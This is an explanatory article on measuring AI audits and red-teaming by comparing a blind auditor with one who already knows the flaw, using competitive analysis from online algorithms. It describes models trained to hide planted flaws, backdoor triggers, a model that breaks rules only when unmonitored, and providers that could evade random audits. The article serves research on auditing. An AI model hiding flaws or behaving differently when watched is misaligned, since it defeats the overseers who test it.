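# Judging AI audits and red-teaming against an auditor who already knows the flaw

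## What does it mean to compare an auditor with one who knows the flaw?

An AI audit is an investigation meant to find flaws in a system's behaviour or training. The auditor may be a person, a team or another AI model. Some auditors see only the system's inputs and outputs, while others also examine its internal workings. Red-teaming is the part of an audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour, for instance with prompts that might get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) traces the practice to war games whose players tried to calm conflicts between a Red and a Blue side before they ended in nuclear war. Red teams now stress-test technical systems to find unforeseen weaknesses.

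What counts as a flaw depends on what the system is supposed to do. In *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a blog post from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, a prizewinner describes a contest whose organisers asked for flaws that the model card had missed. A model card is a document that sets out what a model does well and where it falls short. According to the contest's card, the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Because the card allowed for some failures, a single offensive answer did not count as a flaw. Even an entrant who already knew which questions the model would fail to refuse would have had to ask many of them to prove the claim false.

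Red teams often report how many flaws they found, or how often their attacks worked. Neither number shows whether the search was good, because the flaws may have been easy to find. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies language models for testing auditors, each with a planted flaw, which is a behaviour that researchers deliberately train or prompt into a model so that they know the right answer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) measured how often 14 of these behaviours showed in replies to ordinary chat requests. The rates ranged from about 0.01% to over 80%, with flattery the most frequent. If a fraction ε of replies shows a flaw, an auditor who samples replies at random needs 1/ε replies on average to see it once, a standard result that Srivastava (2026) applies to safety testing in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*.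 The average is about 10,000 replies for the rarest behaviour and little more than one for flattery. Finding the flattery may therefore take no particular skill, and an auditor who misses the rarest behaviour may not have made a mistake.

Researchers can also use planted flaws in an auditing game, where one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a red team hides harmful behaviour in one of two models, and a blue team has to pick out the bad model and work out what is wrong with it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can report a success rate instead of only a count of the flaws found.

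Success rates have the same weakness. Prasanna and colleagues gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, draws of three answers from a model with a planted flaw and asked it to describe the flaw. With the original models, whose makers had trained them to hide the flaw, the auditor got at least the topic right in 38% of draws. The researchers also trained copies on the originals' outputs, and these copies picked up the behaviour but confessed to it more readily. With the copies, the auditor's success rate was 78%. The auditor and the flaws were the same in both cases, so the rise from 38% to 78% came from the change in the model being audited.

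### A benchmark from the theory of online algorithms

A fairer test would measure how much more effort the auditor needed than someone who had known the flaw all along. Computer scientists have a well-developed method for this kind of comparison, called competitive analysis, which Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proposed in 1985. It applies to online algorithms, which receive their input piece by piece and must commit to each decision before the next piece arrives. Competitive analysis compares an online algorithm's cost on each input with that of an optimal offline algorithm, which Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, describes as omniscient because it has the whole input in advance. The ratio of the two costs is called the competitive ratio.

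In the standard first example, which Borodin and Pankratov (2019) work through in *Online Algorithms*, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, but does not know how many days the good weather will last. A skier who knew would pay the smaller of b and the number of days. The ignorant skier can rent for b − 1 days and buy on the next. If the good weather ends before then, both skiers pay the same. If it holds, the ignorant skier pays 2b − 1 and the informed skier pays b, a ratio of 2 − 1/b. With b = 10, that is 19 against 10. No fixed rule has a better worst case, but a skier who picks the buying day at random, with suitable odds, can bring the ratio down to about 1.58 when b is large.

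This approach requires no estimate of how likely each length of stay is. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) give this as the point of the method in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*. An algorithm counts as good only if it stays within some factor of the optimum on every input, so nobody has to guess which inputs are typical. This is also attractive for audits, because nobody has a trustworthy probability distribution over the flaws an AI system might have.

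An audit differs from ski rental in one respect. Weather arrives whether or not the skier does anything, while an auditor learns about a system only by testing it. The theory can handle this. Borodin and Pankratov treat the search for an object at an unknown point on a line as an online problem, in which the searcher finds out at each new point whether the object is there. For an audit, the unknown input is the flaw, the online algorithm is a blind auditor, who does not know what the flaw is or where it lies, and the offline algorithm is an informed auditor, who knows the flaw and must only demonstrate it. For a set F of possible flaws, the competitive ratio of the blind auditor is

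$$\max_{f \in F}\ \frac{\mathrm{cost}(\text{blind}, f)}{\mathrm{cost}(\text{informed}, f)}$$

If the blind auditor makes random choices, the numerator is the expected amount of resources it uses. Resources can be measured in queries, hours or money, as long as the unit is the same for both auditors. This may require conversion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compares red-teaming with a cheap model and with an expensive one by counting each query from the expensive model as 10 to 100 queries from the cheap one. At 10 to 1, 50,000 queries from the cheap model are equivalent to 5,000 from the expensive one. The denominator is the smallest amount of resources that any set of checks needs to establish the flaw, and it can be far from zero.

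Dividing the blind auditor's cost by the informed auditor's cost adjusts for what any auditor would have to pay to show the flaw. Suppose that one flaw appears only at the end of a long task that costs $500 to run, and that another appears whenever a user types a certain odd sentence, which costs one cent. The blind auditor spends $1,000 finding the first and $100 finding the second. Judged by total spending, the search for the first flaw went worse. But the informed auditor would have paid $500 to show that flaw, so the ratio is 2, and the search wasted little. For the second flaw, the ratio is 10,000.

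The comparison measures the full disadvantage of not knowing the flaw, and some of that disadvantage is unavoidable. No auditor can guess an arbitrary sentence that triggers a flaw, for example. Researchers on online algorithms therefore distinguish the ratio a particular algorithm achieves from the best ratio any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. A ratio of 10,000 reflects poorly on an auditor only if another auditor who also didn't know the flaw could have guaranteed a much lower ratio over the same set of flaws.

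Albers gives a slightly looser definition, under which an algorithm is c-competitive if its cost never exceeds c times the optimal cost plus a constant. The constant is harmless when inputs can grow without limit. But when an audit has a finite list of places to look, a constant as large as the cost of checking them all would make the measure useless, because every auditor who finishes the list would get a ratio of 1. The stricter definition, without the constant, is therefore the one to use here.

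### Who places the flaw, and when

The maximum in the formula is easier to reason about as the move of an adversary, an imagined opponent who places the flaw where it will hurt the blind auditor most. If the auditor's procedure is deterministic, the adversary can work out every step in advance. If the auditor makes random choices, it matters how much the adversary sees. An oblivious adversary knows the procedure but must place the flaw before the audit starts, without seeing the outcomes of those random choices. An adaptive adversary can respond to the auditor's moves as they happen.

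Random choice can help a great deal against an oblivious adversary. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses it to check whether a company that sells access to a language model runs the model as promised. Proving that a single answer is honest takes a lot of computation, so the auditor proves only a random few. If the company cheats on a tenth of requests, and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers it examines, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the company. That number is the same whether the service handles a million requests or a billion. The method works only if the company doesn't know which requests the auditor will pick. If it knew, it could answer those honestly and cheat on the rest.

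In some problems, randomizing doesn't help even against an oblivious adversary. Borodin and Pankratov prove this for a trader who converts savings into another currency over several days. Each day, the trader can convert the share of the savings that a random strategy would convert on average. An auditor who must either run a test or not run it can't split the decision this way.

Randomness never helps against the strongest kind of adaptive adversary, which chooses each move after seeing the algorithm's last one and is credited at the end with the best result possible in hindsight. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a randomised algorithm achieves some competitive ratio against this adversary, a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same ratio. They treat the contest as a game with finitely many possible replies at each step. An adversary strategy that beat every deterministic algorithm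 would also beat any random mixture of them, contrary to the assumption. So no such strategy exists, and at every point the algorithm has some reply that keeps it from losing. A deterministic algorithm can therefore achieve the ratio by always giving that reply.

A flaw that researchers train into a model before an auditing game, and that does not change afterwards, corresponds to an oblivious adversary. A company under audit may be closer to an adaptive one. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that can swap its model for any other that agrees with the answers it has already given the auditor.

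### One flaw in N equal areas

The simplest case has a complete solution. A system has N areas, such as topics of conversation or tools an agent can use, and exactly one contains a flaw. Checking an area takes one unit of effort and always reveals the flaw if it is there. The auditor has to exhibit the flaw, so the audit ends only when the auditor checks the right area. The informed auditor always needs just one check, so the ratio equals the blind auditor's effort.

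A blind auditor who does not randomize gets the same result, "nothing here", from every check until the flaw turns up, so the auditor never learns anything that could change the plan. The strategy is therefore a fixed order of areas. The adversary, who knows the order, puts the flaw in the last area, and the auditor needs N checks to find it. An auditor who never repeats a check cannot need more than N, so the best ratio for a fixed order is exactly N.

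Now let the auditor shuffle the areas, with every order equally likely, against an oblivious adversary. Whichever area the adversary chose, it is equally likely to come up 1st, 2nd, or at any other place up to the Nth. The expected cost is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

and since this holds for every placement of the flaw, it is also the maximum.

No use of randomness can bring the auditor's expected number of steps below (N + 1)/2 when an adversary chooses where to place the flaw. The proof uses Yao's principle, the usual tool for such questions: on its worst input, a randomised algorithm takes at least as many steps on average as the best deterministic algorithm takes on a random input, whatever distribution that input comes from. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in each of the N areas. An auditor who searches in a fixed order without repeats is equally likely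 to find it at each step from 1 to N, so the search takes (N + 1)/2 steps on average, and repeats only add to that. A randomised auditor chooses among fixed orders at random, so its average over all placements is also at least (N + 1)/2. Its expected number of steps for the worst placement must be at least as high as that average.

With N = 8, the adversary can force an auditor who uses any fixed order to check all 8 areas, while a random order takes 36/8 = 4.5 checks on average. With N = 100, the figures are 100 and 50.5. Shuffling saves nearly half the checks, but the extra work of not knowing the flaw still grows linearly with the number of areas. The saving disappears if the adversary is adaptive and may delay its choice, because it can wait until the auditor has checked N − 1 areas, in whatever order, and put the flaw in the one that remains.

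Much here depends on the assumption that an empty area gives no clue about the others. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, studied a search where that assumption can fail. The searcher is looking for a backdoor in an image classifier, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier return a label of the attacker's choosing, and has a list of H candidate triggers, one of which works. If each query returns only yes or no, the best searcher needs H − 1 queries in the worst case, because the searcher only has to name the trigger and one candidate is left after H − 1 failures. If queries return the classifier's actual label, the wrong labels can carry information. Hwang and Seok built two families of classifiers with 24 candidates each, identical in how often each trigger works and in the overall mix of labels each query returns. The best searcher needs 4 queries in one family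 and 7 in the other, compared with 23 when answers are only yes or no. Classifiers that they then trained on real images matched the predicted numbers.

An informed auditor could demonstrate the trigger in one query. If the blind auditor must also use one query to demonstrate it, the competitive ratio is at most 5 in the easier family, at most 8 in the harder one, and 24 with yes-or-no answers. These ratios are calculated from Hwang and Seok's figures; Hwang and Seok don't report any. They assume that the searcher knows every possible classifier and how each would respond, which is far more than an auditor of a language model usually knows.

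### How far anyone has joined the two

Competitive analysis is about forty years old and auditing games with language models date from the 2020s, but the two have rarely been combined. Searches in late 2026 found no paper that reports a competitive ratio for an audit of an AI model. The searches were few and did not fully cover the literature on regret or search theory, so such a paper may exist. The gap may be partly due to how researchers set up their experiments. *Who’s the Evil Twin?* says that most work assumes the auditor knows either nothing or a great deal about the bad behaviour. Calculating the ratio requires running both kinds of auditor on the same flaw and recording the resources each one uses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), a study of tools that answer questions about a model's internal state, describes the case with no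 list of candidates and no labelled examples as both the hardest and the most important for auditing.

Some recent work applies online algorithms to audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives online methods for choosing which of an AI system's decisions an expert should review, and judges them against a benchmark built from the best fixed reviewing rule. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) measures an auditor by regret, the difference between its results and those of the best audit policy chosen in hindsight. Regret is similar to the competitive ratio but uses subtraction instead of division. Both papers deal with a stream of cases to check, and neither auditor is looking for a single flaw of unknown kind.

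Srivastava comes closer with a theoretical result. He considers a model that misbehaves only on a rare set of trigger inputs, and spreads the triggers at random so that each new query has the same small chance ε of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. After m queries, the chance of having hit any trigger is at most mε. He then uses Yao's principle to derive a lower bound on the error in the evaluator's estimate of risk after a given number of queries. The reasoning resembles that for the N areas, with 1/ε in place of N, but he does not include an informed auditor for comparison. Adding one who knows a trigger, and so needs only one query, would give a ratio of 1/ε for an evaluator who samples at random. That figure too is calculated from his result, and he does not state it himself.

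The closest work is *The price of knowing how a network computes* by He, Wu and colleagues (2026). They ask how many trials it takes to certify a claim about a network's inner workings, such as that a small set of components carries out a given task. Let α be the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. Let D be the information per trial, under the best choice of trials, that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. Then any method sure to certify the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, which is about 30 when α = 0.05 and D = 0.1. Because D depends on the true mechanism, the bound holds even for an experimenter who knew the mechanism and chose every trial accordingly. Dividing the number of trials actually used by the bound therefore compares, in effect, an experimenter who doesn't know the mechanism with one who does. In their experiments,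 the median numbers of trials were within a factor of 20 of the bound. They also certified 220 of 223 claims on live language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

He and colleagues also prove that as α shrinks towards zero, an experimenter with no advance knowledge of the mechanism attains the bound, so the ratio tends to 1, far from the N of the simplest case. Their experimenter starts with a claim to test and spends most of the effort gathering evidence, which an informed experimenter must also do. A blind auditor has no claim to start from, and in the case of the N areas, all the extra effort goes into finding out where to look.

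## What must the informed auditor still pay for?

An auditor who already knows about a flaw still needs resources to demonstrate it. In the case of N equal areas, the informed auditor always needed one check, but the total is harder to calculate when some checks take more resources than others or when a flaw needs several results to establish it.

*Query Strategies for Priced Information* (Charikar, Fagin and colleagues, 2000) gave the standard model. A known rule combines several true-or-false facts into a verdict. Each fact has a price, and the buyer pays for one at a time until the verdict is certain. In the paper's example, an investor will sell some shares if at least one of analysts A and B makes a certain valuation and at least one of analysts C and D makes another. The investor may not need all four opinions, since one "yes" from each pair is enough to decide to sell. In an audit,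 the facts are the results of checks, and the rule determines which results would establish the flaw.

A set of facts is a proof if it settles the verdict whatever the remaining facts are. An informed auditor buys the cheapest proof. Charikar and colleagues judge buyers by their competitive ratio against the price of that proof. They considered using a buyer's highest possible bill, but for the rules they study, an adversary can force any buyer to purchase every fact, so all buyers would look equally bad.

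### Three checks at three prices

Suppose three checks take 1, 4 and 10 units of resources, and any one of them may reveal the flaw. The first could be a batch of prompts, the second a long task with tools, and the third a round of extra training meant to bring out hidden behaviour. The table shows how many units each auditor uses if exactly one check reveals the flaw.

| Price of the revealing check | Informed auditor | Cheapest first | Dearest first |
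|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (ratio 1) | 15 (ratio 15) |
| 4 | 4 | 5 (ratio 1.25) | 14 (ratio 3.5) |
| 10 | 10 | 15 (ratio 1.5) | 10 (ratio 1) |

The competitive ratio is 1.5 when the cheapest checks come first and 15 when the most expensive come first. An auditor may pay 15 in either order, but in the second order may pay that much to find a flaw that a check costing 1 would have shown. If the three checks had equal prices, every order would have a ratio of 3.

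No fixed order does better than 1.5, because the adversary can again hide the flaw from every check but the last. The auditor then pays 15, and the informed auditor pays at most 10. The argument extends to any list of prices $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_n$. Among the k cheapest checks, one comes last in the auditor's order. If only that one reveals the flaw, the auditor has paid for all k of them, while the informed auditor pays at most $c_k$. Every fixed order therefore has a ratio of at least

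$$\max_{k}\ \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k}{c_k}$$

and cheapest first achieves exactly this. For ten equal prices the value is 10. For ten prices that double from 1 to 512 it is just under 2, because all the cheaper checks together cost less than the next one on the list.

Randomizing the order of the checks helps only slightly here. If the auditor always starts with the cheapest check but randomly swaps the order of the other two in about 9% of audits, the worst expected ratio against an oblivious adversary falls from 1.5 to about 1.47.

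### When one result is not enough

Some flaws take more than one result to establish. For example, to show that a model breaks a rule only when nobody seems to be watching, an auditor needs one check showing that it breaks the rule without a monitor and another showing that it follows the rule with one. The auditor can run both checks on coding tasks, where they cost 1 and 20, or on financial tasks, where they cost 3 and 4. Positive results from both checks in either field establish the flaw. Charikar and colleagues draw this kind of condition as a tree of gates. An AND gate gives "yes" if all its inputs are "yes", and an OR gate if at least one is. Here, each pair of checks feeds an AND gate, and the two AND gates feed an OR gate at the top.

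An auditor who finishes the coding checks before starting the financial ones can spend more than necessary. If the first coding result is positive, the second negative, and both financial results positive, the auditor spends 28 to prove a flaw that could have been proved with the two financial checks alone for 7, a ratio of 4.

Charikar and colleagues avoid this by balancing the spending across the branches of the tree. Their algorithm picks each check in three steps:

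1. Every check that the auditor has not yet bought starts as a candidate, at its own price.
2. The auditor works up the tree. At each gate, one candidate arrives from each branch. The auditor adds its price to the amount already spent in that branch, divides the sum by the branch's size (explained below), and keeps the candidate with the lowest result.
3. The auditor buys the candidate that reaches the top, works out which gates its result settles, and drops any branch that no longer matters. The process then starts again, until the top gate has an answer.

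The size of a branch reflects how many places in it could hold a decisive result. A tree can simulate an AND gate of size k if all but k of the results can be fixed so that the verdict is the AND of the remaining k. Simulating an OR gate is defined the same way. At an AND gate, the algorithm measures each branch by the size of the largest AND gate the branch can simulate, and at an OR gate, by the size of the largest OR gate.

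Every branch in the example has size 1, so the auditor only has to compare spending. The auditor first buys the coding check that costs 1. If it is positive, the next coding check would bring spending on coding to 21, while the first financial check would bring spending on finance to 3. So the auditor turns to finance, and if the first financial check is positive, buys the second as well, since that brings spending on finance to 7, which is less than 21. If both financial results are positive, the audit ends at a cost of 8, against 7 for the cheapest proof. Over all possible results, the worst ratio falls from 4 to 1.6.

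The main theorem gives a general bound on the balancing algorithm's ratio. Let k be the size of the largest AND gate that the whole tree can simulate, and l the size of the largest OR gate. The ratio is at most the larger of k and l, whatever the prices. For some prices, no deterministic algorithm can achieve a ratio below this bound. In the example, k and l are both 2, so balancing guarantees a ratio of at most 2 for any four prices.

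No algorithm can always do better. An adversary can price each of the k checks that form the largest AND gate at 1 and make all the others free. It then answers "yes" to the first k − 1 of those checks that the buyer makes and "no" to the last. The buyer has paid k, but the last check alone would have proved the verdict for 1. The same argument works for OR gates with "yes" and "no" swapped.

The proof that balancing achieves the bound works up the tree from the single checks. Suppose an AND gate has branches of sizes $k_1, k_2, \dots$ that add up to $k$, and the cheapest proof of a "no" costs $c$. Since one negative branch is enough, this proof lies within a single branch $j$. By the previous stage of the argument, the algorithm finds it before spending more than $k_j c$ there. If the algorithm spent more than $kc$ in total without finding the proof, it must have spent more than $k_i c$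 in some other branch $i$. The purchase that took it past $k_i c$ had a result above $c$ in step 2, while the candidate from branch $j$ had a result of at most $c$. The algorithm would have chosen the candidate from branch $j$ instead, so it must find the proof before spending more than $kc$. A proof of "yes" needs a "yes" from every branch. The algorithm overpays for each of those by a factor of at most $l$, so it overpays for the whole by at most $l$ too. OR gates work the same way with the roles reversed.

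For a plain list of n checks, any of which may reveal the flaw, the theorem gives a worst ratio of n. For a tree of alternating two-input AND and OR gates, with the same number of AND and OR levels, the worst ratio is only $\sqrt{n}$, or 16 for 256 checks. With equal prices, an adversary can still force the blind auditor to buy all 256 checks, but the ratio is lower because the informed auditor now needs 16 checks to prove the result either way.

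The theorem covers the worst possible prices. For a particular price list, the best ratio can be much lower, as with the three checks, where it is 1.5 instead of 3. Charikar and colleagues give a second algorithm that achieves the best deterministic ratio for any given prices. Instead of using fixed sizes, it calculates how much an adversary can make any buyer spend before the buyer finds a proof that costs at most x. For the three checks, that amount is 1 when x is 1, 5 when x is 4, and 15 when x is 10. The largest ratio of that amount to x is 15/10, or 1.5, as before.

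They also prove that every tree has a set of prices at which all algorithms have the same competitive ratio. A simple case is three interchangeable checks with equal prices. At such prices, we can't use the worst-case ratio to tell a thoughtful auditor from a careless one.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Proving that a model is clean with the three checks costs at least 15. Any skipped check might have revealed a flaw, so even an auditor who knows the model is clean has to run all three to convince others. The blind auditor runs the same three, so the ratio of their costs is 1 in any order. Even running the most expensive checks first, which had a ratio of 15 on a flawed model, gets a ratio of 1 on a clean one. When any single check may reveal the flaw, the informed auditor is therefore a useful benchmark only if there is a flaw to find.

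Other rules leave some room for skill. In the example with coding and finance, one negative result from each field proves that the flaw is absent, so a proof can cost as little as 4 out of a possible 28. Charikar and colleagues also study the search for a number in a sorted list. Two neighbouring entries, one too small and one too large, prove that the number is missing, however long the list is. Similarly, if a model that refuses a request under heavy pressure always refused it under lighter pressure too, an auditor could test only the heaviest pressure. But a flaw with an odd trigger could break that pattern.

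All these proofs also apply only to a given list of checks. A model can pass every check on the list and still have a flaw that only another check would reveal.

### Flaws that show only now and then

So far, a check has always given the same result. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a flaw may show in one reply and not in the next, even when the prompt is the same. If it shows in a fraction p of replies, the chance that n independent replies all look normal is $(1-p)^n$. For an auditor to see the flaw at least once with probability 1 − d, the number of replies must be about

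$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/d)}{p}$$

With p = 1/1000 and d = 5%, that is about 3,000 replies. The informed auditor needs them too, because knowing what to ask and what to look for doesn't make the model misbehave on demand. An auditor who stops at the first bad reply needs 1,000 on average, but has to plan for 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The right value of p is the one for the most revealing prompt, because the denominator is the least work needed to prove the flaw. Suppose a behaviour shows in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations but in 1 in 10 replies to a particular question. An informed auditor would ask that question and see the behaviour after 10 replies on average. A blind auditor who samples ordinary conversations needs 1,000, so the ratio is 100. If the experimenters don't know about the question, they will assume the informed auditor also needs 1,000 and calculate a ratio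 of 1.

Searching in random order also loses most of its benefit when the flaw rarely shows. Suppose the flaw is in one of 8 topics and shows in 1 in 1,000 replies on that topic. An auditor who gives up on each topic after 3,000 normal replies, and comes to the right one last, uses 21,000 replies on the other seven. Taking one reply from each topic in turn is better. It finds the flaw after about 8,000 replies on average, whichever topic it is in, against 1,000 for the informed auditor, a ratio of about 8. When one check was enough to settle a topic, shuffling reduced the ratio for 8 topics to 4.5. Here it makes almost no difference, because the auditor goes round the topics about a thousand times and the order matters only in the last round.

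An auditor may be able to estimate a risk before seeing it occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the probability that each query produces a given behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities grow predictably as the set of queries gets larger. The method can therefore use 1,000 test queries to predict the worst among 100,000. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

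This affects the ratio if the two auditors must meet different standards of evidence. Suppose even the most revealing query draws out the behaviour only once in 10,000 replies. A blind auditor who may submit a forecast could then use fewer resources than an informed auditor who has to produce an example, and the ratio would fall below 1. The comparison is fair only if both must supply the same kind of evidence.

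### Prices that nobody knows in advance

Charikar and colleagues assume that buyers know all the prices before they start. Auditors often don't, since an experiment that looks like a day's work may take a month. *No Price Tags?* (Nadimpalli, Qiao and Rubinfeld, 2025) studies the case where prices are unknown. In its model, the auditor pays into the checks bit by bit, and learns a check's result once the payments into it reach its hidden price. Money paid into an unfinished check is lost.

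Their benchmark is weaker than the informed auditor because it uses the prices but not the results. They assume each result is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and compare a strategy's average cost with the lowest average that any strategy can achieve when the prices are known. *Query strategies for priced information, revisited* (2020) also measures a strategy against the best achievable expected cost, and contrasts this with the benchmark that Charikar and colleagues use, the cheapest proof.

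Even against this weaker benchmark, hidden prices can be very expensive. Take a system that passes only if all n checks succeed, which is an AND rule, and let the prices be the numbers from 1 to n in random order. An auditor who knows the prices starts with the cheapest check and stops at the first failure. The check with price i is needed only if all the cheaper ones succeeded, which has probability $1/2^{i-1}$, so the average cost is at most

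$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{i}{2^{i-1}} = 4$$

however long the list is. An auditor who doesn't know the prices and must never be wrong pays an amount that grows in proportion to n. To prove this, Nadimpalli and colleagues look at how the auditor has divided the money just before total spending reaches n/2. If $a_i$ has gone into check i, the chance that this covers its price is at most $a_i/n$. Added over all the checks, these chances come to less than one half. More than half the time, then, the auditor spends n/2 without learning a single result, and the average cost is at least n/4. For 100 checks, that means at least 25 against at most 4, a ratio of at least 6.25, calculated here from the numbers in their proof.

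The AND rule becomes easy if the auditor may occasionally be wrong. With 100 checks that each fail half the time, an auditor can say "the system fails" without testing anything and almost certainly be right. Nadimpalli and colleagues therefore also study a rule called Tribes, for which neither verdict is a safe guess. The checks form $2^w$ groups of w checks each, and the verdict is "yes" if all the checks in at least one group succeed. The average cost is at most $4 \cdot 2^w$ if the auditor knows the prices. If the prices are hidden, it is at least proportional to $w \cdot 2^w$, even if the auditor is allowed any fixed error rate below a quarter. The ratio of the hidden-price cost to the known-price cost therefore grows at least in proportion to w, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of checks.

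One of their strategies for hidden prices is to pay into each check in proportion to its influence, the probability that changing its result would change the verdict. When all the checks have equal influence, the payments stay equal, so the cheapest checks finish first even if nobody knows which they are. For the three checks priced at 1, 4 and 10, equal payments total 3 when the first check finishes, 9 when the second does and 15 when the third does. The informed auditor would pay 1, 4 or 10, so the ratios are 3, 2.25 and 1.5. Hiding the prices raises the worst ratio from 1.5 to 3.

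The same example can separate the cost of not knowing the results from the cost of not knowing the prices. Suppose each check independently has an even chance of revealing the flaw. The cheapest proof costs 4.625 on average, including the cases where no check reveals the flaw and the proof costs 15. The best strategy with known prices costs 5.5 on average, and equal payments with hidden prices cost 7.5. Not knowing the results therefore adds 0.875, and not knowing the prices adds another 2. Comparing only with the informed auditor would combine these two amounts, although better cost estimates could reduce only the amount added by not knowing the prices.

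Some checks are closed to an outside auditor, whatever its budget, because the developer decides what the auditor may see. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has employee-like access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked for METR under earlier terms and had only Anthropic's internal report to go on for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The informed auditor in the denominator needs the same access as the blind auditor. Otherwise, the ratio will combine the effect of knowing the flaw with the effect of being allowed to run more checks.

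## How close to the informed auditor can a blind search get?

When the flaw could be in any of N equal areas, a blind auditor needs more effort relative to an informed one as N grows. In other audits, the auditor may know where to look but not how much effort the flaw will take, or may have a few methods and not know which will work. A blind auditor can then keep this ratio of efforts below a fixed number, however much effort the flaw takes. The results below come from search theory, and the audits in this section only illustrate them.

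### Budgets fixed in advance

Suppose an auditor suspects that extra training will bring out a hidden behaviour, but doesn't know how much training it takes. The auditor must choose the length of each run in advance because the training schedule depends on it, and if a run is too short, the next one must start from the beginning. The informed auditor knows that T hours are enough and does one run of that length.

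*Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) describes the same problem for someone who resubmits a job to a cloud service with longer and longer time limits. In this problem, called online bidding, a player makes rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays the sum of all the bids.

The standard solution is to double the budget each time: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If T is just above 8, the first four runs fail and the run of 16 succeeds. The auditor pays 31 and the informed auditor just over 8, a ratio of almost 3.9. In general, the worst case is a T just above one of the budgets, $2^k$, and the ratio is then below

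$$\frac{1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k+1}}{2^k} = 4 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

If budgets grow by a factor a instead of 2, all the runs together use at most a/(a − 1) times the budget of the last run, which is at most a times T. The total is therefore at most a²/(a − 1) times T. This multiple is 4.5 when a is 1.5 or 3, and it is lowest, at 4, when budgets double.

No fixed rule can guarantee a ratio below 4. Suppose an auditor promises a ratio of r. Because T may be just above the longest run so far, total spending after the next run can be at most r times that longest run. Let q be the factor by which the latest run raised total spending. That run is 1 − 1/q of the total, so the next run can raise the total by a factor of at most r(1 − 1/q). If r is below 4, this limit is always less than q, because q + r/q ≥ 2√r > r. The allowed factor therefore keeps shrinking until it falls below 1, which is impossible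 because spending can't go down. With r = 3.5, the largest allowed factors are 3.5, 2.5, 2.1, 1.83, 1.59 and 1.3. The next would be 0.81, so there can be no eighth run.

Choosing the first budget at random lowers the average, because the adversary no longer knows where the gaps between budgets are. Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems*, analyse a rule that draws a number ξ evenly between 0 and 1 and then uses the budgets $r^{\xi}, r^{\xi+1}, r^{\xi+2}$ and so on. Wherever T lies, the first sufficient budget is $T r^{\zeta}$, where ζ is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of $r^{\zeta}$ is (r − 1)/ln r, and the total cost is at most r/(r − 1) times the last budget. The expected ratio is therefore at most

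$$\frac{r-1}{\ln r} \cdot \frac{r}{r-1} = \frac{r}{\ln r}$$

This ratio is 2.89 for doubling (r = 2). It is lowest when r = e, where it equals e, or about 2.72. Chrobak and colleagues proved in 2008 that no randomised rule does better.

Doubling also suits an auditor who may lose access without notice and wants to have finished the longest possible run by then. According to *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024), at any time t an auditor who doubles will have finished a run of length at least t/4, and no fixed schedule can guarantee more.

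The factor of 4 arises only because each run starts from scratch. An auditor who can save the partly trained model and continue from there can train until the behaviour appears. The total training is then T, so the ratio is 1.

### Several methods, one of which works

Now suppose the auditor has m methods, only one of which will reveal the flaw, after an unknown amount of work T. The auditor can switch methods at any time without losing progress. *Optimal Constructions of Hybrid Algorithms*, by Kao, Ma and colleagues, studies this situation for a computer with several programs, one of which will solve a problem while the others may run forever.

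The auditor can give each of the m methods an hour in turn. When the right method has had T hours, no other method has had more, so the total is at most mT and the ratio is at most m. No fixed rule guarantees a lower ratio, because for any T the adversary can work out which method will be the last to receive T hours and make that the one that works. By then, every other method has had at least T hours, so the total is at least mT. The auditor who took one reply at a time from each of eight topics was taking turns in this way, which is why the ratio there was about 8.

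Randomising doesn't help here, a result that Kao and colleagues credit to Azar, Broder and Manasse. With N equal areas, a random order nearly halved the ratio because the auditor knew that one check would settle each area. Here, the auditor doesn't know how long to persist with a method. Suppose there are two methods, and the auditor works in rounds, doubling the total time spent on each method every round and choosing at random which goes first. If finding the flaw takes exactly as long as the right method has run by the end of a round, the expected ratio is 1.75, which is better than 2. But if it takes slightly longer, the auditor finds the flaw only in the next round, and the expected ratio is about 2.5.

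Taking hourly turns among three methods for 3,000 hours requires about 3,000 switches. In *Further Connections Between Contract-Scheduling and Ray-Searching Problems*, Angelopoulos (2015) calculates how much the ratio rises if the auditor switches less often. If each round is twice as long as the last, the auditor makes about 33 switches, but the ratio approaches 6 instead of 3. If each round is 10% longer than the last, the auditor makes about 148 switches, and the ratio approaches 3.3. These figures are calculated from Angelopoulos's formulas. The ratio can be higher in the first few rounds.

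### When switching means going back

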